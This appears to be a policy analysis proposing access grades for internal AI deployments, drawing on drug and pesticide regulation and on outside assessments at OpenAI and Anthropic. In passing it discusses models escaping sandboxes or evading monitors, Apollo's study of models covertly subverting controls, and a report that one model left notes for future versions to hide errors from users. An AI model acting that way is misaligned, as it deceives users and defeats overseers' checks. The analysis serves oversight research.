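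Boards and regulators may still want a short label. The company could report the highest score together with the criteria that produced it, so the fleet would be "grade 3 for reach and autonomy" and the chat "grade 3 for people and duration". Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and which tiers restrict them. These details would fit beside the label.

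Work can also continue under a high grade. *Recursive Governance* separates an agent's tier from the decision to quarantine it, because automatically quarantining every top-tier agent would make them all useless. If a top grade meant a ban, managers would have a strong reason to dispute every score.

### Whether ability should raise the grade

The same access is more dangerous with a more capable model, which may escape a sandbox that held its predecessor and can give a malicious employee better help. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for access to AI in general, ties access to a system's capability. For the most capable systems, it recommends considering each user's legitimate need, the safeguards in place and the consequences of misuse, and it calls for identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access. Above a further capability boundary, it holds that nobody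 should build or deploy a system under any access arrangement.

Pesticide rules make a similar adjustment. Genetically altered and non-native microbes can multiply after a trial ends, and a ten-acre test of a microbe that can spread could affect a much larger area. The small-scale exemption therefore doesn't automatically apply to certain tests of these microbes. Researchers must notify the EPA first, and the agency decides whether they need a permit.

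It seems better to grade access alone and let the model's ability change the triggers than to add ability to the grade as a fifth criterion. For instance, a model that can't find new security flaws might run for eight hours before the monitoring gate applies, while a model that can find them might run for one. If ability were part of the grade, the grade would change whenever testers revised their estimate of it, even if access stayed the same. Managers could also dispute a grade by disputing the test results.

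This creates a circular problem, because testers can't measure a model's ability until they have access to it. Until it has test results, the company could assume a new model is more capable than its predecessor and apply the stricter triggers. Testing would begin under tight conditions, which the company could relax if the model turned out to be weaker than expected.

### Changes that require a new grade

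Drug regulation also offers a model for deciding when to regrade. The amendment rules on eCFR require a company to amend a trial's plan if it wants to exceed the planned dose or length of exposure, significantly increase the number of subjects, or drop a test that monitors safety. The company must submit the change to the FDA and get approval from an independent ethics board before making it. If the change would remove an immediate danger to the subjects, the company may make it at once and notify the FDA and the board afterwards.

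For AI, a higher dose could correspond to new permissions or more agents, and a longer exposure could correspond to longer unattended runs or a later end date. Loosening a monitor would resemble dropping a safety test. The exception for urgent changes is especially useful because a company could restrict access immediately but would have to wait before widening it again.

Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or context. That works for an office assistant that changes twice a year, but it would be hard to do for the constantly changing systems Kwon and Casper describe, because fully reviewing each daily version would take up all of the company reviewers' time.

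Drug rules again suggest a compromise. Plans for phase 1 trials need to specify in detail only the elements critical to safety, and sponsors can leave design changes that don't affect those elements to the annual report. Testers in a sandbox could similarly change tasks or prompts freely as long as the barriers, monitoring and end date stayed the same.

Small changes still need a cumulative limit. If a company has 100 users and adds 10% each week, no single increase looks significant, but after 26 weeks there are almost 1,200 users. The company should therefore compare each change with the situation at the last review, not the previous week. A rule requiring a review whenever the number of users had doubled since the last one would apply in the eighth week.

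### Splitting one deployment into many pilots

Any trigger based on size gives managers a reason to divide a large deployment. If the limit is 200 users, a company could give a model to 3,000 people through 20 pilots of 150 each, and no pilot would trigger the extra conditions.

Pesticide rules apply the 10-acre limit to a cumulative total, so ten separate one-acre plots use up the whole allowance. But each pest has its own limit, unless a company tests against several pests at the same time and place, in which case they share one. If AI rules similarly gave each purpose its own allowance, a manager could get three by dividing software work into coding, debugging and code review. It would be safer to count all the users of a model together, whatever they use it for, and to treat successive checkpoints as the same model.

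The EPA's requirement to destroy crops after a trial also extends, in the copy of the rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site, to crops later grown on the same land if they could reasonably contain residues. AI pilots can similarly leave model output in code and training data, so a company that ends 20 small pilots but keeps all their output has not fully undone them.

A drawback of adding up pilots is that a small, harmless test could trigger a review just because other teams have used up the allowance. That review can be short. The rule only needs to make sure that somebody looks at all the pilots together, not to forbid the test.

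No set of numerical limits will prevent every workaround. Under the EPA's manual, exemptions are not definitive, and the agency may require a permit even when a trial meets every condition. A company's safety team would need similar power to raise a grade when a deployment stays within the limits but they clearly don't capture the risk.

### The cost in speed

Grading can delay useful work, including safety research. The FDA's experience suggests that unclear requirements cause some of the delay in drug trials. The FDA (2026) said that some companies submitted more manufacturing data than they needed for their first trials in people. In June 2026, it clarified its requirements for that stage and said that submitting only the required data could save 6 to 12 months of development time. This is the agency's own estimate, published with a plan to speed up drug development. Still, an AI developer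 that defines a grade's conditions precisely would avoid some of the same waste, because teams wouldn't have to guess what reviewers want.

Pressure for speed can also change the standards. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that the agency will by default require one rigorous study for a new drug instead of two. Roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved each year over the previous five years had needed only one, and a former head of the FDA's drug centre supported the change. A threshold can be reasonable when a regulator sets it and unnecessary decades later. AI thresholds will probably become outdated much sooner, so each should have a review date and a written reason, so that reviewers can tell whether the reason still holds or the limit has merely become inconvenient.

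AI developers can't take as long as drug trials do. Phase 1 alone lasts several months, while some AI developers release new models only weeks apart. Automatic conditions, such as expiring accounts, cause little delay, but human reviews cause more, especially if every small expansion of access has to wait for one.

Approving several steps at once would reduce the waiting. In phase 2 and 3 trials, drug companies are supposed to write likely changes into their plans from the start. An AI developer could similarly approve a plan for 10 engineers to use a model for two weeks, then 50, then 200. Each expansion would go ahead on schedule unless monitors found a problem on a list agreed in advance, so the team would wait for one review instead of three.

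## Can anyone outside the company check the grade?

A company that grades its own deployments can check its records to see whether staff kept to the limits. Outsiders usually can't see the limits or the records, so they depend on what the company publishes, what it tells regulators in private and what it lets an outside assessor examine.

### What a developer could disclose

Charnock and colleagues group their proposed disclosures under four heads. The ones that would help most in fixing a grade come under usage and governance:

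| Head | What the developer would disclose | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of the computing used to run models internally | Deciding how strict the triggers should be |
| Usage | The tasks, the length of unsteered runs, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | Autonomy and part of reach |
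| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, how the developer has attacked them, and results on tests for misalignment | Whether the grade's conditions are in place |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, the rough number and seniority of users, and how often the company revises its practices | People and part of reach |

Suppose a company discloses that about 900 employees use a model, that it typically runs for hours without human steering, that it changes training code, and that it isn't allowed to handle customer data unsupervised. On the hypothetical scales in the previous section, the model scores 2 for people and 2 for autonomy. Its reach is at least 2 but could be 3, because outsiders can't tell from a list of prohibited uses everything the company permits.

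The company's answers don't include how long each deployment had run. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for this and for the number of deployments active at once, but gave both a lower priority. Readers could roughly estimate duration from a series of reports, since a model that appears in two successive quarterly reports has probably been in use for about three months.

There is also a shorter list for companies that find the full table too burdensome. It covers the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. Only the last item would help much with a grade. The list omits the number of users and the length of runs.

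Disclosure has risks. Describing where models work in the training pipeline could reveal trade secrets. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal use could push competitors to do the same. Details of monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model avoid it. Companies might also look less closely at their own practices if they had to publish whatever they found.

Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and share the details in confidence with regulators or trusted assessors. Companies could delay some information, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, and report computing as a proportion or trend. They could be more open about how they train models to behave well than about the filters and monitors meant to catch violations, because disclosing the training methods generally exposes fewer weaknesses.

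Disclosing the facts needed for a grade seems to carry little risk by these standards. A competitor learns little from a range such as "between 500 and 1,000 users", and an attacker learns even less. Companies already publish related figures, such as Anthropic's count of more than 30,000 agents at work and OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work, but neither shows how many employees use a particular model, which a grade would require.

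Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They expect developers to have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a record that regulators can later hold against them. But that record deters developers only if someone eventually discovers that it was wrong, and few people will be able to notice because the summaries that California requires are confidential.

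### What outsiders have seen so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have given non-public versions of their filters to government testers in Britain and the United States. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered questions in writing and in conversation.

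Investigators examined the Hugging Face incident on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had only two days, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that there were no good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. Access alone might therefore not be enough to check a grade for a large fleet of agents.

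Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing assessors inside companies for longer periods. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. That could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for grades, because a grade describes the arrangements around a model and nobody can test those by sending the model questions.

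### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched a pledge by Anthropic to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The first agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

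| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
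| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Apollo's task is the most relevant to internal access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before continuing to develop frontier AI. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The claims are that training has not rewarded subversion, that strong tests have not found a tendency toward it, that no model has ever attempted it during internal deployment, and that the developer can detect any reasoning behind it. The pilot will examine the same four claims at OpenAI.

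The concern has some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an earlier OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

The claim about internal use will be hard to establish because "never" covers every session. If assessors read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of a million and find no attempt, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 attempts in the million. That estimate also depends on the assessors recognising any attempt they read, which is what the claim about detection is meant to establish. Automated monitors can search every transcript, but then the result depends on how reliably the monitors detect attempts.

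A favourable result would apply only to the models and periods that OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal deployment and detection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its working conditions as essential.

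Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, though not what it would have shown.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes stricter terms for unreleased models. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about unreleased models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will still publicly report which access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

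### The dispute over employee-level access

thezvi welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That last omission matters most for grading, since a grade would be one of those commitments.

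The assessors themselves support part of this. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI's own announcement acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In October, METR said that outside researchers should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

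Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, believes the company is quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, so he may not be neutral, but he knows how the company has dealt with outside investigators.

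OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement it signed in September. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

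The access falls short of the pledge. Some of the limits are reasonable, because an assessor with an employee's permissions is one more insider who could leak or misuse a model. Security is a weaker reason for choosing which employees may talk to the assessors, since those employees already know the company's secrets and the assessors have accepted confidentiality terms. Letting any employee approach the assessors would add some risk of a leak, but it would make bad practices much harder to hide.

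OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up on the pilots in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks. It would cover more models and examine how test results affect release decisions.

### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A full review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below that threshold, so the first rule did not require a full review of a report on that model.

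The rules for the review itself are strong. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must also comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

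A reviewer of Anthropic's document can judge whether the company's reasoning follows from its description of internal use, and may ask questions, but has no stated right to inspect the logs. OpenAI's assessors can see some original records but have less freedom to publish. To check a grade, an outsider would need both access to the records and freedom to report the result.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and, in its October assessment, examined research speed at the company. Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment, so even a well-placed assessor may be able to give readers little to check.

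About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is close to the check that thezvi finds missing at OpenAI. The reviewer would be well placed to audit grades if the policy contained any. For now, a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, but would struggle to judge whether an internal deployment counted as "large-scale". Employees are another check, because many of them see the unredacted Risk Report and they can report possible breaches anonymously.

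### What company records can settle

An assessor with access to the right records could settle some of a grade without asking anyone's opinion:

| Criterion | What records can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People | Accounts and weekly users, matched against staff and contractor lists | Whether each role needs the access |
| Reach | Permissions and network connections | What the model could reach if a barrier failed |
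| Autonomy | Length of runs, number of agents, time between approvals | Whether the approver understood the change |
| Duration | First and last use, expiry dates | Whether a new checkpoint continues an old deployment |
| Purpose | Whether a written test plan exists | Whether people used the model for that test |
| Reliance | How much of the model's output the company kept | What work would stop without the model |

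The records have to be complete, and a company might leave some out by accident. An assessor could start a few runs without telling the people who maintain the logs, then check whether those runs appear. The assessor could also compare the logs with computing use. If the logs account for 6,000 processor-hours in a week in which the company spent 10,000 on running models internally, someone has to explain the other 4,000. Both checks work best if the models can't edit the records.

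Purpose and reliance are harder to establish because much of the evidence is in conversations, which is why Anthropic's R&D Automation Index relied partly on Slack messages. OpenAI's assessors have no Slack access, so they lack one of the best sources for telling whether a "test" has become a team's normal way of working.

Interviews could partly replace those messages if the assessor chose people at random from the usage logs. If the company chose them, it might pick the people who know the model best and leave out the product team whose deadlines depend on it. The assessor could ask 20 users what they would do if the model disappeared the next day. If 12 said they would miss a deadline, the share among all users would probably be between 39% and 78%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to reject a claim that the model was only on trial.

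An assessor could keep the logs and interviews confidential and publish only a single line confirming that a deployment was "grade 3 for reach and autonomy", which would avoid most of the problems that worry developers. The agreement between OpenAI and Transluce would probably prohibit publishing even that line for a model that exists only inside the company.
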